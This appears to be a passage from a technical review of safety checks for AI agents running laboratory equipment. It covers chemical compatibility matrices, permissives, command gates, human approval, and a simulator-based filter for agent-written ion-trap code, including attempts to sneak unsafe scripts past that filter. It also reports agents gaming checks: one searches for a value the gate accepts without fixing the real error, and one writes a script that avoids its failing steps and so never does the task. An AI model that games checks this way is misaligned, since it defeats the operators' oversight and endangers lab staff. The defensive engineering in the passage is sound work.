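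A checker also needs a rule for substances that aren't in its database. The U.S. Coast Guard's rules for chemical tankers and barges, in eCFR's *Compatibility of Cargoes* (1980), treat an unlisted hazardous cargo as incompatible with every other cargo until the Coast Guard assigns it to a group. A laboratory could sensibly treat unlisted substances the same way.

The opposite default caused an error in tests by Zhang and colleagues. They had a committee of language models review synthesis plans. A fixed rule in the software then discarded any objection it could not match to a record, and approved the plan if none remained. In one case, the committee's arbiter rejected a plan because the amounts, temperature and reaction time all fell short of the published procedure, but the software approved it anyway.

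### Rules from safety data sheets

A laboratory can also take its rules from safety data sheets, the documents that suppliers provide with their chemicals. A sample sheet for bleach in a Los Angeles County bulletin (2026) warns that acids, rust removers, toilet bowl cleaners and products containing ammonia react with it to produce chlorine and other irritating gases. A developer could turn that warning into a rule by hand or use a system such as LabGuard, which translates written rules into checks. Data sheets are useful because they describe the actual product, including its strength (here, 5 to 10% sodium hypochlorite) and any proprietary mixture that a public database omits.

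Data sheets are less consistent than the matrix. Quigley and colleagues found that some sheets for acetic acid listed it as incompatible with ammonium salts. It is incompatible with some of them under some conditions, but it doesn't react with ammonium chloride or many others. The sheets also tend not to specify whether an incompatibility would cause a fire or only spoil the product. A checker that followed them literally would block harmless mixtures and miss any incompatibility the supplier left out. It should at least search the sheets for both substances, since an acid's sheet may not mention bleach.

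ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals to prevent misuse, but that check would not stop someone from mixing two ordinary but incompatible cleaning products.

### When the inventory is wrong

Suppose a pump is about to move acid into a waste bottle that contains bleach. If the inventory lists the bleach, the software looks up the pair in the matrix and finds that it produces chlorine, so the command gate refuses the transfer. If the inventory lists the bottle as empty, the software has no pair to look up, so it finds no hazard and the pump starts. Chlorine then forms in the bottle, even though the matrix was correct and the code ran properly.

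Such a record can easily become inaccurate. A technician may pour in leftover bleach by hand, or a program may crash after the pump has run but before it saves the transfer. Someone may click "bottle replaced" and get called away before replacing it. OSHA's *Chemical Reactivity Hazards*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator, therefore starts by identifying which chemicals are present, then turns to how they react.

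Even rare inventory errors can make the checker miss a large share of dangerous requests, because the agent usually plans from the same inventory. Suppose that an acid rinse comes due 1,000 times when the bottle contains bleach, and that the record wrongly lists a compatible chemical 20 times. When the record is correct, a competent agent will usually send the acid elsewhere. If it makes a mistake in 5% of those 980 cases, it requests 49 dangerous transfers, and the checker blocks them all. In the other 20 cases, the agent requests the transfer and the checker allows it. The checker therefore misses 20 of 69 dangerous requests, or 29%, even though only 2% of the records were wrong. This share grows as the agent gets better at chemistry, although the number of accidents stays at 20. Like the shared thermocouple pocket, the shared inventory database creates a common-cause failure.

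Better record-keeping helps, as in Google's VERID framework, which tracks the contents of every container and applies compatibility rules to that record before each block of commands. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, report that the record survived a communication failure mid-run, so the agent could continue where it had stopped. But they tested the framework only with dyes and water, so their results don't show how well the compatibility rules work.

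One of their experiments also shows that a record of what each well contains can be wrong even when the robot logs every transfer. The agent planned a series of dilutions that should each have halved the dye concentration. But the pipette drew from the bottom of the well, where dense dye had settled, so it carried forward about 68 to 70% of the dye each time. Software that assumed perfect mixing would have recorded the wrong concentration for every well after the first.

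A cheap independent measurement can catch the worst errors. A scale under the waste bottle cannot identify bleach, but it can show that a supposedly empty bottle weighs 400 grams too much, and the command gate can then block every transfer until a person checks the bottle. Separate bottles and tubes for acid and bleach would be better still, because they make it much harder for software to cause the accident. The Coast Guard requires this kind of separation on ships, with two barriers, such as an empty tank or a void space, between incompatible cargoes and no connected pipes or vents.

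### From pairs to mixtures

A bottle with n substances contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten substances make 45 pairs, and 100 substances, the most the Worksheet allows in one mixture, make 4,950. Computers can easily handle this many pairs. *Encoding Reactive Chemical Hazards and Incompatibilities in an Alerting System* (May and Sayle, 2015) presents a checker with 1,375 rules, mostly from CAMEO Chemicals, that took about 7 milliseconds per reaction.

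False alarms are the harder problem. If each harmless pair had a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, a bottle with ten compatible substances, which form 45 pairs, would trigger at least one alarm 90% of the time. Staff who see a warning for almost every waste bottle will probably stop reading the warnings.

A mixture can be dangerous even if every pair of substances in it is safe. AIChE's *Using the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet* gives an example in which two liquids hardly react with each other, but adding a common acid produces a powerful explosive. The program does not predict this because it compares only two substances at a time. Checking every group of three would be impractical, since 100 substances make 161,700 such groups and few data exist for most of them. AIChE considers reactions that need three or more chemicals relatively uncommon in nature,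 apart from catalysed reactions in living organisms. That is more reassuring for a bottle with three or four known contents than for a shared bottle that has collected waste for a month.

A chain of two-chemical reactions is probably a more common danger. Quigley and colleagues point out that a chart may show no hazard for calcium carbide and copper. But the carbide reacts with moisture in the air to form acetylene, which can form an explosive compound with copper. To catch this, the software would have to predict the products of each reaction and run them through the matrix again. Johnson and Farr ruled that out for their version because it could not predict products. Later versions list gases that a pair might give off, which would at least warn of the acetylene if the record included water.

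### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix doesn't include amounts, so it returns the same result for a drop of acid left in a tube as for a full litre, although the drop would release far less chlorine. A developer can add thresholds, and May and Sayle's rule format allows conditions such as "more than 10 g", but someone then has to choose a safe threshold for each pair.

Concentration causes both false alarms and missed hazards. Johnson and Farr generally assumed concentrated solutions, pure solids or gases at substantial pressure. Concentrated sulfuric acid reacts violently with water, so a checker may warn against mixing even well-diluted acid with anything watery. Quigley and colleagues also found that NOAA's matrix predicted a possible fire from hydrochloric acid and calcium hydroxide, a mixture that gets hot but contains nothing that could ignite. For a pair of acids, it predicted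 only heat, although the mixture would also give off a highly toxic gas.

Johnson and Farr also left reactions above 100 °C or 3 atmospheres out of the matrix, because they had spills and storage in mind. If the bench switches to a high-boiling solvent and runs at 120 °C, an empty cell is little help in predicting the result.

The order and speed of mixing can decide whether a reaction is safe, but a lookup based on pairs of chemicals ignores both. Students learn to add acid to water because a little water poured into concentrated acid can boil and spatter, yet the lookup returns the same answer for either order. It would also have returned the same answer at Bayer CropScience whether operators heated the vessel before or after feeding in the methomyl.

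A catalyst can make a mild reaction violent, and it may be present only as a trace of metal left from an earlier experiment, which few inventories would list.

New compounds are a particular problem for a self-driving laboratory, since making them may be its purpose. A user can enter a reactive group in place of an unlisted chemical, but someone has to choose the right group. Software can try to assign groups from a compound's structure. May and Sayle did this with structural patterns, but their pattern for organometallic compounds at first matched anything that contained a metal. One of NOAA's 68 groups is called "Insufficient Information for Classification", and a command gate should probably refuse any command involving a chemical in that group.

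The checker looks up the substance named on the label, so if the label is wrong, it checks the wrong substance. A barcode doesn't prevent this, because it identifies the bottle and not the liquid inside.

Finally, the database can contain mistakes. AIChE's *CRW v 4.0.2* reports that the Worksheet had put 17 strong reducing agents in the group for mild ones, so it failed to predict certain known hazards. Until 2009, the program also ignored the water in 188 records for solutions and wet mixtures. A laboratory that copies the matrix into its own software would have to copy the corrections too.

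### What calorimetry adds

Calorimetry is the measurement of heat that a process gives off or absorbs. It can answer questions about amount and temperature that the matrix can't. If a mixture of mass m and specific heat capacity c gives off heat Q and loses none to its surroundings, its temperature rises by

ΔT = Q / (m × c).

The matrix would return the same warning, or the same empty cell, for a reaction mixture and for one a tenth as concentrated, even if only the first could boil. Suppose a litre of the more concentrated mixture weighs 0.8 kg, has a heat capacity of 2 kJ per kg per °C, and gives off 100 kJ. Its temperature could rise by about 62 °C. Starting from 60 °C, that would take it far past the solvent's boiling point of 82 °C. At a tenth of the concentration, the rise would be about 6 °C and the mixture would stay below boiling.

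The Coast Guard uses a simple version of this measurement to correct its own chart. First, a tester behind a safety shield adds 0.5 mL of one liquid to 0.5 mL of the other and waits at least ten minutes. If nothing violent happens, the tester mixes about 20 mL in a vacuum-insulated flask with a thermocouple, using ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1, since equal amounts may not be the worst case. If the temperature rises by more than 25 °C or gas appears, the pair counts as incompatible. Otherwise, the tester repeats the mixing in a 50 °C bath as a final test. The flask is insulated because a small sample in an ordinary test tube loses heat quickly and can look much safer than a full tank.

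The results can override the chart, either to allow a pairing or to forbid one. For example, the chart allows fish oil next to sulfuric acid, but the list of exceptions forbids it.

Chemists have more sensitive instruments for reactions that start slowly or only when hot. Differential scanning calorimetry heats a few milligrams at a steady rate and records the heat flow, which shows roughly the temperature at which decomposition begins. The measured starting temperature depends on the heating rate and the instrument's sensitivity, so a safe operating limit has to be well below it. Accelerating rate calorimetry heats a sealed sample in small steps until it begins to warm itself, then keeps the surroundings at the sample's temperature so that almost no heat escapes. This shows how fast the temperature and pressure would rise in a runaway reaction. A reaction calorimeter measures heat while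 a pump adds a reagent. If the reaction releases less heat than the added amount should produce, unreacted material is building up, as it did at Bayer.

A test covers only the materials and conditions tested. Its result may not apply to a later batch with a different impurity, and heat measurements alone can miss a small release of toxic gas. Testing is also slow for an agent that proposes a new mixture every hour. A laboratory's robots could run the 0.5 mL test before any larger batch, but they would need an enclosure that can withstand a dangerous reaction.

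### How often are checkers wrong?

The most important figure for a checker is the share of dangerous mixtures it lets through, and nobody seems to have published it. Without that figure, a laboratory cannot give the checker a probability of failure on demand (PFD), as it would for a trip.

Excessive warnings are better documented. May and Sayle ran their checker on 1,566,049 reactions from US patents before they had encoded the groups for strong acids, strong bases and alcohols, and it flagged 1,431,165 of them (91%). Its more specific rules, such as those about a named chemical, flagged 41% of the reactions. Chemists meant these substances to react, and some of the warnings were surely correct, so the 91% is not a false alarm rate. But a command gate that blocked every flagged pair would prevent most synthesis. May and Sayle partly blame their source, NOAA, which designed its tools for emergency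 responders rather than people running experiments.

These results suggest using a checker mainly where nothing is supposed to react, such as in waste bottles, storage cabinets and rinse lines, where a false alarm usually just means using a second bottle. For an intended reaction, a chemist can approve the particular combination within set limits on amounts and temperatures, supported by calorimetry.

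No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a rule-based checker with a language model on the same incompatible mixtures. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether models notice when a laboratory record contradicts a synthesis plan. The best model reviewer approved 1 of 33 contradicted plans and 5 of 33 plans with a missing fact, but it also withheld approval from 21 of 34 sound plans. When asked only about a single quantity, two models judged 60 and 63 of 64 cases correctly. Models may therefore do better with a narrow question, such as which reactive group a new compound belongs to, than with a whole plan. But the cases mostly concerned quantities, vessel ratings and handling conditions, so they don't test whether a model would beat the matrix at predicting that a mixture will release chlorine. A fair comparison would need a set of mixtures with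 measured outcomes, including harmless mixtures. May and Sayle listed such a set as still missing in 2015.

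## How do permissives limit what an agent may ask an instrument to do?

A permissive applies before an action starts, while a trip acts during it. At Bayer CropScience, a working temperature permissive would have kept methomyl out of the cold vessel, but a high-temperature trip would probably have acted too late. On the reactor bench, a permissive might keep the heater off until coolant is flowing. If debris then blocks the cooling line halfway through the reaction, the permissive no longer applies, and only a trip can cut the heater.

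Some hardware, such as a flow switch in series with the heater's contactor, both stops the heater from starting without coolant and cuts the power if the flow stops later. But many conditions that a laboratory wants to impose on an agent are hard to wire. No switch can detect that a recipe is missing from an approved list, or that the agent has used up its runs for the day. A command gate can check such conditions before every tool call.

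*Safe-SDL* proposes a sequence that combines the two. The software reserves the equipment, records its state, simulates the command and checks the predicted states against the safety limits before sending the command to the hardware. It aborts if the readings then depart too far from the prediction.

### A permissive for the reactor's heater

Suppose the agent calls `set_temperature(T)`. The gate could evaluate the following condition, in which ∧ means "and":

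allow = (F ≥ 0.5) ∧ (S = closed) ∧ (40 ≤ T ≤ 75) ∧ (r ∈ R) ∧ (n < 20) ∧ (h = a) ∧ (C = signed)

- F is the coolant flow in litres per minute, S is the state of the reactor's shield, and T is the requested temperature in °C.
- r is the recipe for this run, and R is the list of recipes that a chemist has approved.
- n is the number of runs the agent has already used, out of 20.
- h is the program that currently has the heater reserved, and a is the program making the request.
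- C is a technician's signature confirming that the bottles are where the inventory lists them.

The researcher asked for temperatures up to 80 °C, but the gate allows requests only up to 75 °C because the trip acts at 81 °C and the vessel may overshoot. The agent can't use the top 5 °C of the requested range, but the trip rarely acts.

The agent requests 60 °C. The coolant flow is 0.8, the shield is closed, the recipe is on the list, the agent has used 11 runs and has the heater reserved, and the technician signed that morning. Every term is true, so the heater starts. Two hours later, the agent sends the same command for its next run, but the flow has dropped to 0.1. One false term makes the whole condition false, so the gate refuses the command and returns the reason, a flow of 0.1 against a minimum of 0.5. The two commands are identical, so no check of the command's text could tell them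 apart.

The condition depends on accurate inputs, so F and S should come from sensors, and the agent should be unable to edit R, n or C. If the flow meter stops responding, the gate should treat that term as false, which engineers call failing closed. A meter stuck at 0.8 is a harder problem because it keeps sending fresh, plausible values. A trip that used the same meter would fail along with the permissive.

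### What a permissive can check

Telling the agent about the limits is a poor substitute for enforcing them. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) advise laboratories to treat an agent as a "fallible operator", since a model may misread or misapply its instructions. The team, who work at the Advanced Photon Source, an accelerator-based X-ray facility near Chicago, recommend enforcing limits in the firmware or the control system where possible, and otherwise in ordinary tool code that the model's output cannot change.

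The most familiar permissives concern the state of the equipment. At the Advanced Photon Source, a program called the Bluesky Queue Server runs measurement procedures one at a time, and agents can reach it through a tool server called BAIT MCP. An agent can read a motor's position during a scan because reads run in the background. But a command to move the motor needs the slot the scan is using, so the Queue Server rejects it until the scan ends.

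This protection covers only requests that pass through the Queue Server. Du and colleagues point out that it cannot detect a person moving the motor by hand or a second program sending commands directly. BAIT MCP also has no human approval step. Whoever connects an agent to it has to add one, or the agent's commands will move hardware without review.

Another kind of permissive is a list of approved methods or control channels, with everything else refused by default. A gateway between the agent's computer and the control system can let the agent read selected channels and write to only a few of them. Changing the agent's code or prompt does not lift the restriction, because the gateway runs elsewhere. The list still depends on the care of whoever approved it. A heating method that is fine for one solvent may be dangerous for another, so approving the method and the materials together is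 safer.

Quantity limits can cover temperatures, volumes, speeds, exposure times or the number of commands per minute. But a limit on each command does not limit the total. If the gate allows additions of up to 5 mL, an agent can make 20 of them and pour 100 mL into a 50 mL vessel. The gate therefore has to keep a running total that persists across restarts.

A budget may also change how the agent behaves. Liu and colleagues ran 23 simulated campaigns in which an agent based on Claude Opus 5 chose among 28 archived measurements. With a tight budget, it typically reached the best sample on about its seventh choice. When the budget covered all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best sample on its 21st choice. Only one campaign had the full budget, so this difference may be due to chance.

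Exclusive claims prevent two programs that both have permission to use an instrument from giving it conflicting commands. Once a program claims the instrument, the software refuses or queues requests from anyone else until that program releases it. Du and colleagues recommend that the claim record its owner and scope, expire safely if the owner crashes, and allow an operator to revoke it. If a reactor's claim expires this way, the crashed agent may have left the vessel hot, so the heater should go to its safe state before another program can claim the reactor.

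Finally, a permissive can require a person's certification of something that no sensor reports, such as which vial is in which holder.

### The Toronto study

The Toronto experiment shows how such checks work over a full campaign. Liu and colleagues wanted to know which oxidant best turns a simple starting material into an organic dye. The agent proposed the oxidants and amounts, chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared all 28 wells of the plate by hand. The agent then chose the order of measurement, submitted the injections and interpreted the results, but it never mixed or heated anything.

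A researcher gave permission in two steps. The agent drafted the campaign's limits (its objective, measurement method, injection volume, number of injections and permitted wells), and the researcher approved them once. A separate switch let the researcher enable agent execution or turn it off at any time. With both permissions in place, the agent needed no approval for individual injections. It could not approve its own campaign, run an unregistered sample or delete records.

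The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room. The software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution was switched off | 1 | Agent process |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent process |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| Another session had claimed the instrument | 2 | Device service |
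| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Device service |

The refusals made up 2.6% of the tool calls, but many tool calls only read or analysed data. Ten of the refusals were for attempts to submit individual wells, and 31 of the agent's injections went ahead, so the software blocked roughly one in four attempted injections.

Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent had instructions to treat a refusal as information it could use to correct itself. It mostly did so sensibly. When execution was off, it posted its request in the project room for the researcher to review. When another session was using the instrument, it resubmitted the wells one at a time, and when the queue was full, it postponed its request.

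The count excludes a thirteenth refusal, which came after the last campaign injection. The researcher asked for another attempt at two failed wells, and the agent resubmitted one while somebody was operating the instrument directly through the vendor's software. The device service refused the resubmission because, unlike the Queue Server at the Advanced Photon Source, it could detect that the instrument was busy with work from outside its own queue.

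None of the 12 refusals prevented a dangerous action. Eleven concerned queues, duplicates and competing claims, and the other enforced the researcher's decision not to enable the agent yet. Liu and colleagues describe the checks as "operational rather than chemical", since they control which requests reach the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. The stakes were also low, because a mistaken injection wastes a fraction of a microlitre of sample and a seven-minute run.

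The more protective limits never had to block a request, because the agent never asked for an unapproved method or tried to exceed its injection budget. The researcher had raised that budget partway through, outside the approval step. This is good evidence about the agent's behaviour on one plate, but it does not show whether the two checks would have blocked such a request.

Where a check runs determines which requests it covers. Nine of the 12 refusals came from checks in the agent process, the program that runs the agent's tools. Those checks cover only requests that go through that program. The device service runs on the instrument's own computer, so its checks would also apply to requests that another program submitted through it.

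The emergency stop, which nobody used during the campaign, is a permissive despite its name. It turns off agent execution and blocks new submissions until a person releases it, but it does not interrupt an injection that is already running. That is reasonable for a short measurement. On the reactor bench, the same design would leave the heater on, and a person who pressed the button might walk away believing that the vessel was cooling. The bench would need a separate stop that cuts the heater and the feed pumps.

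### A bridge to a flow-chemistry robot

Permissives matter more when an agent's requests start chemical reactions. In *La Agente Óptima*, Müller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to RoboChem-Flex, a robot that mixes reagents and pumps them through a reactor under bright lamps. Over five days in July 2026, the agent raised the yield of a known reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 valid experiments. It had no direct access to the pumps and sent its requests to RoBridge, a small web service on the robot's computer.

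RoBridge tracks which of nine phases the robot is in. These include idle, ready and running, as well as phases for waiting for a technician, maintenance and errors. RoBridge rejects any request that does not fit the current phase, and reports the phase and the action that would change it. It allows only one campaign at a time and rejects any request to start a second. Within a campaign, the agent can queue any number of runs, and the robot performs them in order.

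The limits on each run come from the robot's current software configuration, which is safer than relying on a document that may be out of date. The operator's table allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the reactor's lamps accept only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The agent found these five values in RoBridge's description of the robot and planned with them.

A remote agent cannot check whether the vial in holder A1 contains what it should, so RoBridge requires a technician to certify the layout.

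1. The agent fills in a form listing the chemicals, the stock solutions and, if it wants, the position of each vial.
2. RoBridge checks the form before it bothers anyone. It rejects CAS numbers with a wrong check digit, holders that do not exist, two vials in one position, and volumes too large for a holder.
3. A window opens on the robot's own computer. It is not reachable over the network, so the agent cannot click through it.
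4. The technician logs in with a name and PIN, corrects the table until it matches the vials in the machine, and signs it.

No campaign can start without this signature. If the technician cancels or does not respond in time, RoBridge applies nothing and returns to its previous phase.

This is probably the best available check on a fact that only a person at the bench can see, but it has two gaps. A technician who copies a wrong label into the table will certify the wrong chemical. The certificate can also go out of date. The technician certified the vials the day before the agent began its campaign. An operator can put the robot into maintenance to work on it by hand, and RoBridge then restores the earlier phase, which may be "ready". Someone who swapped two vials during that work would apparently have to remember to start a new certification.

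RoBridge also limits how long the robot may keep trying after a fault. Many faults are temporary, such as a sensor that times out, so RoBridge normally restarts the campaign by itself. It does not restart after faults that would recur, such as an impossible recipe. If the same fault happens twice in a row, it stops and waits for a person, whatever the type of fault. It treats two faults as the same if they share the type of error and the device or setting involved, even if details such as times and volumes differ. It saves the count to disk, so restarting the server does not reset it.

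### When a request passes but is still wrong

The agent's first real run, R0042, met all of RoBridge's conditions and then failed at the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instrument that measures the product. The agent had asked for an acquisition time of 1.64 seconds, but the instrument accepted only values such as 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. Before the agent could intervene, its monitoring program queued a second run with the same setting. The agent then asked RoBridge to stop the campaign.

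The agent mistakenly changed the time to 1.6 seconds. The operator noticed that the request had left out the type of measurement, so the instrument had used a default meant for hydrogen. The product had to be measured by its fluorine, for which 1.64 seconds was correct. RoBridge had no rule that linked the time to the type of measurement. If the agent had resumed with only its first correction, the instrument would probably have accepted the run and measured the wrong element.

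Nothing dangerous happened, but the same pattern could cause trouble on a reactor. An agent that treats each refusal as a problem to solve may find a value that satisfies the rule without fixing the underlying error. If the gate refuses 180 °C, the agent might try 100 °C, then 80 °C, then 75 °C. The gate accepts 75 °C, which keeps the vessel below the solvent's boiling point, but the agent may have misread the procedure, and the reaction may need to run at 18 °C.

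Detailed refusal messages make this kind of search easier, but without them the agent in Toronto could hardly have recovered from a full queue. A sensible compromise is to explain every refusal but treat repeated ones like repeated faults. If a safety limit causes two refusals of the same kind, the gate could hold the agent's requests until a person has reviewed the plan. Refusals caused by a full queue would not need review, since the agent only has to wait.

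### Human approval at a particle accelerator

Osprey, a software framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, relies more heavily on human approval. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) separates read-only work, such as analysing old data, from operations that write to a control system. Writes require a person's explicit approval under the facility's policy. Plan review is optional according to Osprey's documentation, and an operator can turn it on with a short typed command, although *Safe-SDL* describes Osprey as requiring approval of every plan.

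The laboratory uses Osprey at its Advanced Light Source, an accelerator that supplies light to more than 40 experimental stations. Losing the beam usually stops work at all of them for at least 30 minutes. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) report that the accelerator's version requires an operator to approve all write access. Osprey also lets a facility set a permitted range for each control channel and list the channels that an agent may or may not write to.

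In the demonstration, a user asked the agent to open and close the gaps of certain magnets while measuring the beam's size. The agent looked up the range of gaps from the previous three days, wrote a script to sweep through that range, ran it and plotted the results. The sweep took about an hour, and preparing it took minutes instead of the usual several hours. A single successful experiment is weak evidence of how well the limits would stop a bad command.

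A range limit also depends on the agent choosing the right channel. The accelerator has more than 230,000 channels, and the agent must translate a phrase such as "ID gap" into exact channel names. If it picks the wrong magnet and sends a value within that magnet's permitted range, the limit will not catch the error. A short list of writable channels makes this mistake less likely, and an operator who knows the machine may notice it.

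How much the operator can notice depends on what the approval covers. The sweep had 30 gap settings in each direction, so approving one script could release about 60 movements per device. An operator can easily judge a single request for 180 °C, but would find it much harder to spot a loop that runs once too often or starts from the wrong end in a page of unfamiliar code. Simulating the script before anyone approves it may catch more of these errors.

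## How can agent-written code and continuous control be checked before hardware responds?

An agent that picks one action at a time from a fixed list is fairly easy to check, because a command gate can check each action and its numbers before anything moves. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) place such fixed lists at one end of a spectrum and programs written by the model at the other. While it runs, a program can calculate a setpoint, repeat a step a hundred times or act on a measurement, so the values that reach the hardware may not appear in its code.

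Suppose the agent writes a script for the reactor bench that runs a reaction at 40 °C, measures the yield, and raises the temperature by 5 °C for as long as the yield improves. No number in the script is above 40, but if the yield keeps improving, the ninth run will be at 80 °C, over the gate's limit of 75 °C. Heating is slow enough for the gate to check each request as it arrives, so it would refuse that one. Other equipment runs a whole program on its own processor, with nanoseconds between commands, so any check has to happen before the program starts.

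One way to avoid the problem is to keep agents from writing control code. Du and colleagues advise facilities to give agents a few high-level tools whose low-level steps programmers have already fixed. At one beamline of the Advanced Photon Source, the agent passes coordinates to a single tool, which runs the whole scan. In the accelerator's injector, the agent picks the settings for an existing routine that scans the magnets and measures the beam. Du and colleagues consider this arrangement more robust wherever a validated routine exists, but it limits the agent to experiments that someone has already programmed.

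### A gate for an ion trap

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent write new control code but requires authorisation to run it. The system controls a Duke University ion trap, which holds charged atoms in a vacuum with electric fields while lasers cool, control and measure them. ARTIQ, the trap's control system, runs Python scripts that switch lasers and set voltages with nanosecond timing. Bad settings can damage the apparatus.

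The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, can reach the equipment only through a program called the safety filter, which handles each script as follows.

1. A syntax screen reads the code without running it. It rejects listed constructs, such as commands that would start other programs on the host computer, and any branch that it recognises as depending on a measurement.
2. The filter runs the script in an isolated simulator on a separate computer. The simulator records every operation that the script would perform, including signal frequencies and amplitudes, output voltages and switching pulses.
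3. The filter compares each recorded operation with the limits that the operator has set for that particular device. One value over its limit blocks the whole script. If the script uses a device without configured limits, or the simulator is unavailable, the design calls for the filter to block the script and refer it to a person.
4. If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues an authorisation token for the exact contents of that request. The token works once. If the agent edits the script, it needs a new check and a new token.
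5. ARTIQ runs the script and returns the results to the agent. The filter records each decision in a log that the agent cannot edit.

The filter also stores the scripts it has approved and issues a new token for an identical resubmission without simulating it again. An approval can therefore remain in effect after the limits change.

The simulator predates the agent. Riesebos and Brown built it so that physicists could test their programs without tying up the hardware, and they describe it in *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software* (2022). It replaces each device's driver with a simplified model. When a script changes a signal, the model stores the new value and the time of the change, which produces a timeline for every signal. In their tests, the simulator ran 6.9 times faster than the hardware on average, partly because it models the electronics only roughly and does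 not model the ions.

Some actions need a person's approval even if all their values are within limits. For example, turning off the trap's radio-frequency field releases all the ions, and the team then has to reload the trap. An operator can approve such an action by issuing a token with a set number of uses, and can revoke the token later. These tokens also cover instruments that the simulator doesn't model. When the agent tuned a waveform generator to cancel magnetic noise from the power line, its calls to the generator relied entirely on them. With a many-use token, as with one approval for a long script, the operator may not look closely at each setting.

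The agent can't use two of the most hazardous devices. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The simulator records any attempt to operate the valve or its high-voltage line, and the filter rejects the script. The other is an oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It has its own power supply outside ARTIQ, and the agent has no software connection to it. The oven is probably better protected, because a mistake in the filter's configuration can't give the agent access to it.

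Within these restrictions, the agent still wrote code for five stages of calibration, from cooling the ions to measuring how long the calcium ion's quantum state lasts. When the operator asked for faster cooling, the agent shortened the sequence from about 80 to 19 milliseconds. It needed the operator's help when its approach to a problem stalled.

### How the gate performed

Wang and colleagues then tried to get unsafe scripts past the filter on a second ion-trap system at the University of Maryland, which had live control hardware but no signals from trapped ions. They tested 1,932 scripts, some written by a language model and others by hand, each with a predicted outcome. About 250 further tests targeted internal parts, such as token handling.

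The scripts included 631 realistic calibration scripts, which tested whether the filter would obstruct normal work, and it approved all of them. If they were a random sample of future scripts, the false rejection rate would be below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. But they cover only a few standard procedures, and a more unusual experiment might well need a device or function that the filter has to refer to a person.

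The filter also blocked every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, whether the script set the value directly, gave it in the hardware's internal units, replayed it from a recorded pulse sequence or built it up over many loops. Some scripts outside this guarantee passed, because protection depends on the operator's configuration and the code screen, the simulator and the surrounding software still have gaps. The counts of approvals and rejections exclude scripts that the simulator could not evaluate, according to the Maryland group's summary, QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*

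These results do not give a probability of failure on demand. A relay in a trip wears out and fails at an unpredictable moment, but the filter has no language model or other random element in its decisions. It should therefore give the same answer each time it checks the same script against the same limits, even when that answer is wrong. Its failure rate in ordinary use depends on how often the agent writes code that the filter wrongly approves. Wang and colleagues plan a long unattended run to measure that rate.

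A planned change would replace the screen's list of forbidden code constructs with a list of permitted ones. The new screen would reject unfamiliar code by default, so it would sometimes block a legitimate script.

### When a script depends on a measurement

A simulator has to supply a value whenever a script reads an instrument. In the ion-trap system, the simulated light detector always counts zero photons. If a script acts differently depending on whether the ion glows, the simulator records only what the script does when the ion is dark.

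The reactor script has the same problem. Suppose a simulator returns a yield of zero for every run. The script tries 40 °C, then 45 °C, finds no improvement and stops. Both recorded temperatures are well under 75 °C, so the filter approves the script. On the real bench, the yield improves each time and the script goes on to 80 °C. The simulator and the limit check both work properly, but the commands they check are different from the ones the heater receives.

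Riesebos and Brown let the tester choose the simulated inputs, so an engineer could repeat the test with rising yields. That would catch this error, but each repeat covers only one more path. If a script makes ten yes-or-no measurements and can act differently after each, it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible paths. With 100 measurements, it has about 10³⁰. If a measurement also decides how often a loop repeats, the number of paths has no fixed limit, and no general method can confirm that every such loop will stop.

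The filter therefore guarantees only scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements. To adapt, the agent reads the results of a finished run, writes a new script with fixed values and submits it for checking. This approach was enough for the calibrations at Duke, which mostly sweep a frequency or a pulse length through a planned range. But it rules out experiments in which the hardware must respond to a measurement within a tiny fraction of a second, such as resetting an ion as soon as the detector measures its state.

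On the reactor bench, this restriction would barely slow the work, because each run takes an hour and the agent could submit the next temperature separately. A laboratory that needs faster decisions can put the limit in the device itself. If the heater's controller rejects any setpoint above 75 °C, the limit applies on every path through the script, including those that nobody simulated.

### Safe values, wrong experiment

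A script can stay within every limit and still not work as an experiment. The ion-trap simulator records the laser's settings but not its effect on the ion. If the agent picks a frequency that is within the limits but far from the one the ion absorbs, the filter will approve the script and the experiment will measure nothing. Wang and colleagues expect the agent to notice such errors from its results and correct them.

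That plan is reasonable for an ion trap, where a failed measurement mostly wastes time, but it is riskier in chemistry. A script might pump all the reagents into a cold reactor and then heat it to 75 °C. The volumes and temperature are within their limits, but a vessel at Bayer CropScience exploded after operators filled and heated it in the same order. A filter could catch this only if it had a rule about the order of operations or a simulator that included the reaction.

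Several studies that Li and colleagues survey show that a successful test run can be weak evidence that a model did what it was asked to do. In one, GPT-4 wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot using error messages from the manufacturer's simulator. It produced an accepted script in 12 of 17 sessions for a simple task. For a longer protocol, one script ran without errors because it avoided the steps that had caused them, so it never performed the procedure. In another study, GPT-4o translated instructions into formal planning problems. About 94% of these problems had a solution, but only about 25% matched the instructions. Newer models would presumably do better, but a check that looks only for errors would still miss output that is valid but doesn't match the instructions.

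A stricter test compares what the code does with what it should do. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) ran control code from more than 30 language models on a digital twin, a software copy of the control logic of an X-ray beamline, and compared the resulting sequence of events with the expected one. Many of the best models came close to human performance. A laboratory can use the same twin to preview a live experiment, but a new experiment has no expected sequence to compare it with, so a person still has to judge whether the preview makes sense.

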